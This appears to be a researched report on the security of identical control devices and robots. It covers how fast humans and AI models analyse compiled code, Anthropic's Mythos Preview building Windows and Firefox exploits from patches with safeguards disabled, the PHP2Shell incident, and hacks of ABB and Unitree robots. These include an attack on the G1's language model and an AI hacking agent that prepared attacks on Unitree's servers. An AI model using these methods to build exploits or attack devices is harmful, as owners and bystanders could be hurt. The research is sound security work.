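Suppose that a closed design makes every bug λ times harder to find, with K = 1, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 5. With an open design, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. With a closed design, testers find only as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,000 hours with an open one. More bugs remain, so an attacker who could see the design would find one in about 2,000 hours. But the closed design also slows the attacker to a fifth of that speed, so finding a flaw still takes about 10,000 hours.

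Testers inside the company usually have the source code. Anderson argues that this advantage matters little in the long run for a large commercial product, because a few dozen insiders do far less testing than the tens of thousands of outside users who try it before full release.

The argument assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that makers fix them immediately. Anderson did not think these assumptions held in practice. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it draws attention to the conditions that fail.

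For control software, the assumption about immediate fixes is the least realistic. Anderson mentions that IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also have good reason to put off an update that could stop a critical system from working. Suppose a maker tests a controller for 10,000 hours with the source code, sells it, and nobody ever updates it. An attacker without the source code needs 50,000 hours to find a flaw, and publishing the code cuts this to 10,000. Well-meaning outsiders find bugs faster too, but their discoveries improve only the next model. (Announcing a fix may even point attackers to the flaw in the old one.)

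For devices that never receive patches, then, the failure of Anderson's assumption slightly favours secrecy. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems, and better tools for reading compiled code would reduce it. A maker might reasonably keep the source code private for that benefit, but Kerckhoffs's warning still applies to a product whose safety depends on secrecy.

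Finding one bug can also lead people to find others. For some 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors, and no one published an attack on them, partly because few people outside the payment industry had been interested enough to study them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective.

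Another difficulty is that the attacker needs only one bug. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker finds one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has removed the attacker's bug is only about one in a thousand.

Anderson's result describes how quickly people find flaws, but even under ideal conditions it doesn't account for how many machines each flaw affects. An attacker who needs 10,000 hours to break into one controller has much more reason to spend that time if 10,000 other controllers have the same flaw.

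### Making the copies differ

The direct defense against a shared flaw is software diversity, deliberately making units differ so that an attack that works on one fails on another. The simplest step is to give each unit its own password and keys. A maker can also use a compiler that arranges each copy's functions and memory differently without changing what the program does. An owner can buy controllers from several suppliers.

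Suppose a maker divides the fleet equally among m versions and the attacker needs a separate search for each. An attack on all of them then pays when

```
nv > mF + nc
```

At the same invented prices, splitting 10,000 devices between two versions still leaves the attacker a profit of $50,000. Three versions make the attack unprofitable, even if the attacker targets only one. A fleet of 100,000 would need 23 versions to keep each group below the break-even point of 4,445 devices.

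Diversity also makes practice less useful. If differences between the attacker's copy and the target reduce s from 0.5 to 0.01, the chance of succeeding unnoticed falls from 90% back to 16%.

But the second search may be much cheaper than the first. An attacker who knows roughly where a flaw is might only need to adapt the attack to the new arrangement of the code. Suppose the first search costs $200,000 and each adaptation $20. Even if all 10,000 devices are different, the attacker spends about $450,000 to gain $500,000. Diversity therefore helps only as far as it adds work for the attacker, and automation can reduce that work.

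Rearranging the code in each version also doesn't fix errors in the shared design. If every version accepts commands without a password, an attacker can send them without knowing where anything is in memory. Buying from separate suppliers protects better against such errors, unless the suppliers use the same components.

Diversity creates problems for the defender too. The maker has to build, test and sign an update for every version, and engineers have more trouble matching a crash on one unit with a crash on another. A plant with several suppliers needs more spare parts and training. Having more versions also makes it more likely that at least one has a serious flaw. If each version independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, a plant with a single version has a 10% chance that all its controllers are vulnerable. With three versions, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at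 least some are vulnerable rises to 27%. Using three versions makes sense if the plant can keep running on two thirds of its controllers, but not if an intruder who takes over any controller can reach the rest.

These costs have to be compared with those of patching, which may not work well. Allodi and colleagues cite modelling by other researchers in which diversity can cost less than an ineffective patching policy.

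### Weapons that fail together

Identical copies are most dangerous when the machines are armed. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considers how much damage a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own could do before a person could correct it. The damage depends on the weapon's ammunition, speed and range, and on how long it takes someone to intervene. Because identical weapons are likely to share any software flaw, Scharre argues that armies must add up the potential damage from all the weapons of that type in use at once. If 200 drones carry four missiles each, a flaw could cause 800 wrong strikes, compared with four from a single drone.

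Soldiers may make more mistakes than a weapon would, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in exactly the same way. Human variety gives an army some of the protection that software diversity is meant to provide.

Identical machines have failed together by accident. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighter jets lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Their software could not handle the crossing, and testing had not revealed the problem. All eight jets ran the same software, so none could serve as a backup for the others.

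Scharre also discusses the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system first mistook a British Tornado for a missile, and a human operator authorised the shot. The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. A little over a week later, a crew responding to a false missile warning brought their battery to readiness without realising that this would make it fire, and it shot down an American F-18. Human control did not prevent either shoot-down, but Scharre argues that it kept isolated errors from being repeated on a large scale, and that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft.

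The case also shows that differences between people give only limited protection against shared mistakes. Army investigators criticised a culture among Patriot crews of trusting the system without question. People with the same training who believe the same faulty display may well make the same mistake.

An enemy would have a strong incentive to cause such a failure, and might not need to break into the weapons' networks to do it. Besides hacking, Scharre lists false signals and tricks that exploit a weapon's predictable behaviour. Someone who had captured one drone could test false signals on it as many times as needed to find one that worked, then transmit that signal to every other drone in range, possibly with almost no extra effort per drone.

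This case is still hypothetical, because Scharre was writing about weapons that mostly did not exist in 2016, and his examples are accidents rather than enemy takeovers. He prefers to have a person approve each strike wherever possible, so that the person can stop after the first wrong strike. For a remote weapon, that requires a communications link. An enemy can jam the link, which is one reason armies might want autonomous weapons.

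## Experiments on how fast people and AI understand compiled code

The calculations above used an invented figure of $200,000 for the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack. Much of that money pays for skilled people's time. Researchers have measured parts of this work by timing people, and lately AI models, on the same program. In small test programs, the best AI models now work out in about ten minutes what takes good analysts roughly an hour. They can also turn a published fix into a working attack within hours. The experiments used games, servers, a browser and Windows, so applying the results to a pump controller or a robot takes some guesswork.

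### Students against disguised code

Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, ran five experiments in which 74 students acted as attackers. The students worked from the decompiled code of a car-racing game and a chat program, each a little over 1,000 lines long. Two tasks tested whether they understood the program, for example by having them find the lines that count the laps. In two more, they had to change it, for example so that the car never runs out of fuel. The researchers then ran the altered program to see whether the change worked.

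Two of the experiments compared ordinary decompiled code with code in which a tool had replaced every meaningful name with a random one. Master's and doctoral students made 48 of 56 changes correctly in the ordinary code and 32 of 60 in the renamed code. Doctoral students' successful changes took an average of 4.5 minutes in the ordinary code and 9.9 minutes in the renamed code.

A more elaborate disguise had less effect. It adds branches that never run, behind conditions whose outcome is hard to work out from the code, and it made the programs about three times as long. Students succeeded at least as often with it (22 of 28 changes) as without it (21 of 32), though they took 8.6 minutes instead of 5.6. The researchers had to use a mild version because the available tools produced code that made decompilers fail altogether, so a stronger version might well have slowed the students more.

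Compiling a program for a pump controller normally removes the names, so its maker gets the more effective of these two protections without extra work. Since the names are already gone, any further delay has to come from something else.

Average times also overstate the protection if one attacker can pass a crack to everyone else, because then only the fastest attacker's time matters. Among the doctoral students, the fastest time for letting the car cut across the middle of the track was one minute in ordinary code and ten minutes in renamed code. For unlimited fuel, the fastest time was a minute or less with either.

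Skill also made a large difference. Master's students who received only disguised code completed 15 of 20 changes, while bachelor's students given code disguised in the same two ways completed 2 of 38. Ceccato and colleagues acknowledge that students may be far less skilled than real hackers, though they think the best students come close.

*Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella, 2016) reports a later experiment on a method that disguises the data in C programs. The method cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth. If the same ratio applied to the invented $200,000, the cost would rise to $1.2 million, and an attack on identical devices would need 26,667 of them to break even instead of 4,445. That estimate is unreliable, because a ratio measured on students doing set tasks may not hold for a professional team with months to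 work.

### Analysts with a language model to help

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied 24 self-described experts and 24 novices for a total of 109 hours. The researchers wrote two programs, each with 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines. One, RPC, is a server that takes commands in its own encrypted format. The other, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. Participants had to explain how an intruder could read a protected file. Each participant had a language model's help on one program, chosen at random, and worked alone on the other. They could read the decompiled code but not run it.

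The researchers scored each explanation and divided the score by the time taken. When novices used a model, their rate almost doubled, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from the experts' rate. The experts' rate didn't change significantly when they used a model.

One reason may be that the models helped with only part of the work. Experts who used a model analysed functions containing standard algorithms, such as a well-known cipher, up to 2.4 times as fast as experts without one. On two functions that did something particular to the test program, they took more than three times as long. Firmware contains both kinds of code, so a model might help an expert quickly identify the encryption in a pump controller but help little with the rules for when the pump stops.

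The models also invented flaws. Three participants reported a memory error in RPC that didn't exist, because a model had suggested it, and each had spent over twice the average time on the function in question. Asking a model to look for vulnerabilities went with lower scores in general. (People made plenty of mistakes unaided: ten of the explanations written without a model described something wrongly, the same number as with one.)

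Participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 48 studies published up to July 2026, still lists invented findings among the main problems, along with results that other researchers struggle to reproduce. Invented findings matter less to an attacker who has a working copy of the device. The participants had no way to test the supposed memory error, but an attacker can send the device the suspicious input and see what happens.

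### Models working alone

In October 2026, some of the same researchers had nine AI models analyze the two programs without human help (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026, *Humans vs. Machines*). Each model worked on each program five times, using the same decompiler as the human participants. The researchers scored the results on seven points of understanding, such as whether the analyst had noticed that RPC generates a password from the time of day. For comparison, they ranked the 48 earlier participants by points per minute and took the ten best on each program.

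| Analyst | Average score on RPC (of 7) | Average score on Secrets (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
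| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best people on both programs, in that the data rule out a shortfall of more than one point. The models took about 10 minutes on RPC and 11 on Secrets, compared with 75 and 47 for the ten best people.

Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, so its developer can't refuse to serve an attacker, but running it takes data-centre hardware. Gemma 4 runs on a single graphics processor and did much worse, partly because it was bad at fetching code through the decompiler's tools. When the researchers gave it the whole decompiled program at once, its score on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8 with one decompiler and 7.0 with another. It did not improve comparably on Secrets.

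The successful models searched differently from people. People usually move from a function to one that it calls or that calls it, and they keep returning to functions they have already looked at. On RPC, 86% of the best people's looks at a function were repeat visits, compared with 8% of the models'. The models jumped to a function with no direct connection to the last one in 82% of their moves, compared with 7% for people. Both read about the same share of the program. People also renamed functions and left themselves notes, which the successful models never did, although they had the tools for it.

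A model can work like this because everything it has read stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 Windows and Linux programs to check how often ordinary software would fit. With a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the share that didn't fit ranged from 1.9% of Linux system programs to 39.1% of Windows applications. The sample included no firmware as such. The program in a simple pump controller would probably fit. The complete software of a humanoid robot probably wouldn't, but an analyst could give the model one program at a time.

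The researchers also replaced the decompiled code with the original source code, including its names. The three best models understood the programs about equally well either way, but they read less of the source code, looking at 33% of the functions in Secrets instead of 73%. This suggests that compilation may do less to hide a maker's designs from these models than from Ceccato's students, who did much worse without the names. The evidence is limited because the models already scored 6 or more out of 7 on the decompiled code, so they had little room to improve. Some may also have seen the programs' source code in training, because it was public by then.

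Neither program contained deliberate obfuscation, and there is little research on code that does. *SoK*, the survey of 246 papers on AI and compiled code, has a category for work mainly aimed at undoing code protection, but no papers in it. The best evidence on how much obfuscation slows an attacker still comes from experiments with students, and nobody knows whether those delays apply to a model that can read a whole program in seconds.

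### How a fix gives away the flaw

An attacker doesn't always have to find a flaw, because the maker may point to it. Suppose the pump controller accepts messages from an engineer's laptop and copies each one into a space in memory that holds 16 bytes. The programmer forgot to check the length, and an update corrects this. (This is another invented example.) Decompiled, the relevant lines of the two versions might look like this:

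```
old:    FUN_0e20(buf, msg, len);

new:    if (len < 17) {
            FUN_0e20(buf, msg, len);
        }
```

Software can match the functions in the two versions and list those that differ. An analyst who looks at this one sees a new limit of 16 and can guess that, in the old version, a longer message runs past the end of the space and overwrites whatever comes next. A long message should therefore crash any controller that hasn't been updated. Getting the controller to do something useful for the attacker is much harder, since the attacker has to choose exactly what to overwrite and get around any protections.

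Writing an exploit for a disclosed flaw used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw disclosed in 2023, took about two weeks. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

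In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported how quickly its models could do the same work. They chose 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all more recent than the models' training data. Each model got the old and new binaries, a decompiled version of the old one, a list of the functions that had changed, Microsoft's short public notice about the flaw, and a virtual machine running the unpatched Windows for testing. In a second test, the models worked on 18 fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and they could see the changes to the source code. Anthropic turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such work.

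| Result for Mythos Preview | Windows, no source code | Firefox, with source code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 21 | 18 |
| Flaws triggered | 18 | 14 |
| Time to first crash | 31 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Full exploits built | 8 | 8 |
| Time to the eighth exploit | About 6 hours | About 12 hours |
| Full exploits by Claude Opus 4.8, the runner-up | 0 | 2 |

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Triggering the 18 Windows flaws cost about $2,200 in computing charges, and building the eight full exploits cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely", the lowest category.

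Mythos Preview did about as well without source code as with it, but the two tests used different flaws and different measures of success, so they don't show that source code is useless to an attacker. The models also had the names of many Windows functions, which Microsoft publishes. Someone comparing two versions of a controller's firmware usually doesn't have the function names.

The "full exploits" covered only part of an attack. Each of the eight Windows exploits gave a user with few privileges complete control of the operating system, but only if the attacker could already run programs on the computer. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, outside the full browser. An attacker would still have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

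### Hours against days, and against years

An exploit's value depends on how many devices are still unpatched when it is ready. Firefox's fixes appear in its public source code before the browser is updated, and the median gap for the flaws tested was 19 days. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour. On Windows, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

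These are among the faster arrangements for installing updates. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* explains that organisations usually wait because they need to check that an update won't crash their systems, and because many fixes require downtime. Both reasons are stronger for a waterworks. Xiao and colleagues mention fixed maintenance windows, promises of uninterrupted service and firmware that only the vendor can change. They expect industrial and medical devices to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

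Cutting an attacker's preparation from eight weeks to six hours matters a lot when owners install fixes within two weeks. It matters less for a controller that its owner updates once in five years, because an attacker who took eight weeks would still have almost the whole five years to use the exploit. For such devices, the larger effect is probably that more people can attack them, including people who couldn't have done the analysis themselves.

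The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of that effect. At the same invented prices, cutting the cost of an exploit from $200,000 to $2,000 lowers the break-even point from 4,445 identical devices to 45. To make an attack on 10,000 devices unprofitable, a maker would need to ship 225 different versions instead of three. This exaggerates the change, because the $2,000 covers only one part of an attack and leaves out the cost of the people who set up the test. But even if the true cost were $20,000, an attack would break even at 445 devices, and many industrial products sell in larger numbers than that.

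### Is control software different?

Windows and Firefox are among the most widely discussed programs in the world, and a model's training data includes a great deal about them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised this point in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026). They expected Mythos Preview to be least able to find flaws in software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems, medical firmware and older embedded systems. But they didn't think this made such devices safe, because an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and might then find flaws that Anthropic's own engineers wouldn't know how to look for.

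This was a prediction, and the tests since then bear on it only indirectly. The Windows results weaken it a little, because they show that a model can manage without source code. Doria and colleagues' results also count somewhat against it, because RPC uses a message format invented for the test, and three models worked it out. Later sections cover researchers' trials of AI agents on consumer robots and attackers' use of AI-written tools against PLCs. None of this is a timed trial on industrial firmware, which would be needed to settle the matter.

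Even a model that understood the code would still face practical obstacles. The Windows test depended on a virtual machine that showed at once whether an attempt had caused a crash. For a PLC, the attacker needs either the device or a good emulator, and a crash on the device may leave no useful record. The attacker also needs both versions of the firmware, which are easy to get if the maker posts updates online and harder to get if it encrypts them.

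But much of the software in these machines is common. The Unitree humanoid relies partly on open-source programs, and many devices have an ordinary web page for changing settings. A model that can analyze only these common parts may still find a way in through them. One commenter on the essay doubted that hacking such products requires a model as strong as Mythos, since their software is typically so insecure. If so, the unfamiliarity of the control code provides very little protection.

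Schneier and Lie also complained that Anthropic hadn't said how often the model reports flaws that don't exist. False reports are a serious problem for a maker reading through thousands of reports, but a smaller one for an attacker who can test each report. In the Firefox test, a crash counted only if it happened in the old version and not in the fixed one, and anyone who can run both versions of a product can use the same check.

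### PHP2Shell: fast exploits, few break-ins

In October 2026, many people expected to see the effects of fast analysis outside the laboratory. That August, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz had found two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, they worked with an OpenAI project that looks for such flaws. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider read passwords from a server's memory and sometimes take over the server.

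The PHP Foundation planned to release the fix on 21 October, but news of it leaked the day before. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, records the first scanning tool named after the flaws about ten hours before the fix. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt on 17 October, and nobody has explained how that attacker knew about the flaws. Cloudflare, which also filters web traffic, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions.

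Owners were much slower to update. Nearly a week after the fix, the internet-scanning company Censys could see 11.2 million PHP services running a fixed version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Another 60 million didn't show their version. The count is rough because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number. Most of the updating happened in two days, and then it dropped off sharply.

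Attackers had working exploits and tens of millions of apparent targets, but mass break-ins didn't follow. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. Within days, attacks succeeded against decoy servers that researchers had deliberately made easy to break into. By late October, SC Media UK's headline was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

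Later reports changed it only a little. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempts and a few confirmed break-ins. Security consultant Daniel Card told the magazine he had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but added that nobody can see the whole internet. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction.

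The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and the senders labelled about a third of them as defensive. The low number of break-ins is also hard to interpret, because so many owners reacted. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and others took websites offline, and the most important sites were probably among the first to install the fix. Some break-ins may also be undiscovered, because investigations often take months and an attacker who only read a server's memory may have left no evidence.

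Differences between the copies probably also helped. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP that a server runs to take it over. Websites use a great many combinations of version and build, which gave them unplanned software diversity.

The confirmed break-ins fit that explanation. They mainly involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which use PHP for their administration page, and the owners had left that page open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes the most serious case. An attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain root access on the firewalls. The attacker then decrypted a stored password in a network with links to the US government, used it to list the organisation's user accounts, and tried passwords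 on all of them.

Firewalls on the same firmware release should all contain the same build of PHP, so an exploit that works on one should work on the others. Most control software is more like these firewalls than like the websites. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says PHP also runs the web pages built into many embedded devices. He expects attackers to keep targeting unmaintained copies of PHP for a long time, since some will never be fixed.

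## Laboratory break-ins of robots

Since 2017, researchers have hacked a factory arm, several four-legged and humanoid robots, a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. They often gained full control, usually through simple flaws such as a missing password check or a key that every unit shared. They produced much smaller physical effects than the ones they warned about, partly because robots are expensive to break and can injure people nearby.

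### A factory arm two millimetres off course

The 2017 paper *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, describes how they took over an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed factory arm that can carry 6 kg. The installation cost about $75,000, including its cage. But an attacker could do much of the preparation without a robot, because ABB offered the controller's firmware as a free download, along with a simulator that shared most of its code.

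The controller contains several computers, including one that plans the movements and another that drives the motors. The operator holds a teach pendant, a tablet with a joystick and an emergency stop. The pendant downloads its software from the main computer at every startup. ABB hadn't signed this software, so the pendant would run any image in the right format. Some of the passwords that the parts used with each other were built into the firmware and were the same in every unit of the model.

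Quarta and colleagues attacked a robot controller that they could reach over a network but had no account on. They got in with a built-in password, and also found programming errors that would have let them in without one. They then switched off the login system and loaded their own software. Every program on the main computer ran with full privileges, so a single memory error was enough to take over the computer.

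They used this control to make the arm less precise. The controller keeps a joint on course by repeatedly comparing the joint's actual angle with the planned one and correcting the motor in proportion to the error. The strength of this correction is called the proportional gain. If someone halves it, the joint has to stray twice as far to get the same correction. ABB had encrypted the file that holds the gain, but an attacker could work out the key from the firmware alone.

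The ABB case mentioned earlier resembles that of the altered pump controller. The researchers halved the gain for one joint and commanded the arm to move in a straight line. The arm completed the movement but strayed from its normal path by up to almost 2 mm. An error that size hardly matters when a robot is stacking boxes, but it could ruin a machined part. The researchers measured only the path and didn't machine any parts.

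The researchers also changed the text on the pendant's screen to show the motors as off and the arm in manual mode when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. An operator who believed the display might walk up to an arm that an attacker could start at any moment. On this model, wires connect the emergency stop to a separate safety board that users can't reprogram, so someone who noticed the danger in time could still stop the arm. ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage, switches modes in software. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but its code suggested that an attacker could change the mode without the operator doing anything.

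The most destructive attack altered the robot's calibration data, which corrects for known errors in the sensors that measure each joint's position. Given false values, the controller would try to correct errors that don't exist and could drive a joint past its mechanical limits. Quarta and colleagues put altered calibration files on the controller but didn't start the robot, because they couldn't risk breaking it and had to follow safety rules. Instead, they showed the files to a technician who normally operated the arm, and he confirmed that the files would damage it. They also read the code that supervises speed and position and concluded that an attacker could bypass its checks.

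ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws before publication, although the researchers noted that some were hard to remove completely without breaking the way the controller starts. One weakness was that the controller scrambled its file of user passwords with a key stored at the start of the same file. ABB defended this as intentional, saying the login system was there more to prevent operators' mistakes than to keep out attackers.

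### One key for every Unitree robot

Much of the later work concerns Unitree, the maker of the G1. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, explains that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. So the number of published flaws doesn't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than more expensive ones few researchers can buy.

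On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the way these robots join a Wi-Fi network. The owner's phone sends the network's name and password over Bluetooth, encrypted with a key that was the same in every robot and that Makris had published in July. To pass as an authorised user, a phone only had to encrypt one fixed word. The robot then inserted the network name and password into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could add instructions to them that the robot would run with root access.

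The flaw affected Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 and its humanoid G1 and H1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, explains that all Unitree firmware comes from the same original code. A researcher who bought the cheapest robot dog could therefore find a flaw that could also be exploited on a humanoid.

Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only reboots the robot. They said an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range, but reported no test of this. The claim was plausible because root access includes control of the robot's Bluetooth radio.

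The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes. Makris was also worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing. He told IEEE Spectrum that the police had ignored his and Finisterre's attempts to warn them before publication.

### What the G1 encrypts and what it sends

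That same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that they had broken the outer of the two layers of encryption on the G1's configuration files. This layer uses a standard cipher, and they extracted its key from one of the robot's programs. They found the same key in several G1s, so the layer no longer protects the files.

The inner layer scrambles each file with a series of numbers from a simple formula, in which each number determines the next. Anyone who knows the starting number can reproduce the series and unscramble the file. The researchers identified the formula, but not exactly how the robot chooses its starting number. A computer could try all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible starting numbers, but the researchers hadn't completed such a search. They still considered the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.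 In one table, they credit it with having no built-in secrets, which contradicts their finding about the key.

The researchers recorded the robot's messages to outside servers for ten minutes, capturing each one just before the robot encrypted it. Every five minutes, without notifying its owner, the robot sent about 4.5 kilobytes of data, including its battery state, its orientation, the temperature and torque of each joint, and a list of running services. The recording was long enough to capture only two or three of these messages.

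In the abstract of a longer report, Mayoral-Vilches wrote that the robot also transmitted audio and visual data. According to the joint paper, the robot contains programs that handle sound and video and could send them out, but the limited inspection couldn't confirm that they did.

The traffic figures don't settle the question either. A 4.5-kilobyte message every five minutes averages about 120 bits a second, but the researchers reported traffic to the main server of about a million bits a second. If that rate was sustained rather than a short burst, the recorded messages account for almost none of the traffic.

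The researchers also ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own computer to look for ways to attack Unitree's servers. The servers rejected an anonymous login. The agent prepared connections that used the robot's own certificate, but the researchers held these back for ethical reasons. The paper calls the robot a platform for active cyber operations, but the experiment didn't go beyond preparing an attack.

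### Undoing the maker's obfuscation

Huang, Li and colleagues reported ten flaws in the Go2 in *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (December 2025). They found that Unitree's Android app contained the same shared Bluetooth key that Makris had published, so an attacker could have obtained the key without touching a robot.

Huang and colleagues also connected a computer to the Go2's USB port and copied all the robot's stored software with a publicly available tool, without needing a password. According to the paper, an attacker could use the same port to install altered software that would remain on the robot. This is an inference from the missing protection, and they did not demonstrate it.

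Later that month, Qu, Xu and Xiao (2025), in *Skynet Starter Kit*, went further and changed the robot's behaviour. They presented the work at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Unitree had protected some of its programs with a strong form of obfuscation, which translates a program into instructions for an invented processor and ships it with an interpreter that runs them. An ordinary decompiler shows little more than the interpreter, so an analyst has to work out what the invented instructions mean before reading the program.

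The three researchers managed this, found the parts of the software that determine what the robot may do, and changed them. A G1 AIR, a consumer model, could then perform movements that Unitree had disabled. This is good evidence that someone with a copy of control software can understand and alter it even when the maker has tried hard to prevent it. It doesn't show how much the obfuscation slowed the researchers down.

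The researchers also combined an attack on the robot's language model, which needed only one spoken or written sentence, with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service. They said this gave them full control of any G1 connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker. According to heise online's *39C3*, they put sales of the G1 at over 50,000. They can't have tested the attack on every robot sold, so they must have inferred from how the service works that it would work on any connected G1.

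Qu, who works for the security company Darknavy, also demonstrated an attack to a journalist. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute. At Qu's command, it then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. The physical effect was more direct than the one Quarta and colleagues had produced with the factory arm. The one-minute figure excludes the research that made the attack possible.

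### Laflamme's attacks in 2026

Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, found further flaws in the Go2 in early 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) describes one in the phone app, which lets owners write small programs for the robot. The Go2 ran these programs as root without checking whether someone had altered them.

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and published two attacks in August. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains how they work. One starts from a network connection to the robot. The G1's chatbot accepts files meant to add to its knowledge, but it didn't properly check their names. An attacker could choose a name that placed the file in a folder of trusted programs, then have the robot run it with root access.

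The other attack starts over Bluetooth. Unitree had replaced the key shared by all its robots with a separate key for each one, which should have prevented a repeat of the 2025 attack. A nearby phone could request a robot's key, but only in an encrypted form that Unitree's servers alone could decrypt. But the servers decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking whether the account holder owned the robot.

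With that key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He then used a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth program to gain root access. The robot loads this program at a random place in memory, which makes such errors harder to exploit, so he used the chatbot flaw to find its location. Other researchers had already broken the encryption on the firmware, which helped him.

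Unitree handled these reports much better than those of 2025. It fixed the ownership check within about two months and paid $5,000 to Laflamme, who called the cooperation close to ideal. But owners could still obtain their own robot's key in late August, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The magazine couldn't confirm that any firmware release stopped either attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the Bluetooth flaws in every version up to 1.5.2.

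Laflamme warned that an attacker could spy through the camera, replace the robot's AI models or disable its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 40 kg, so a collision could injure someone. Root access makes all three attacks plausible, especially after the demonstration to Yicai Global, but Laflamme's experiment did not demonstrate them.

### Can robots infect one another?

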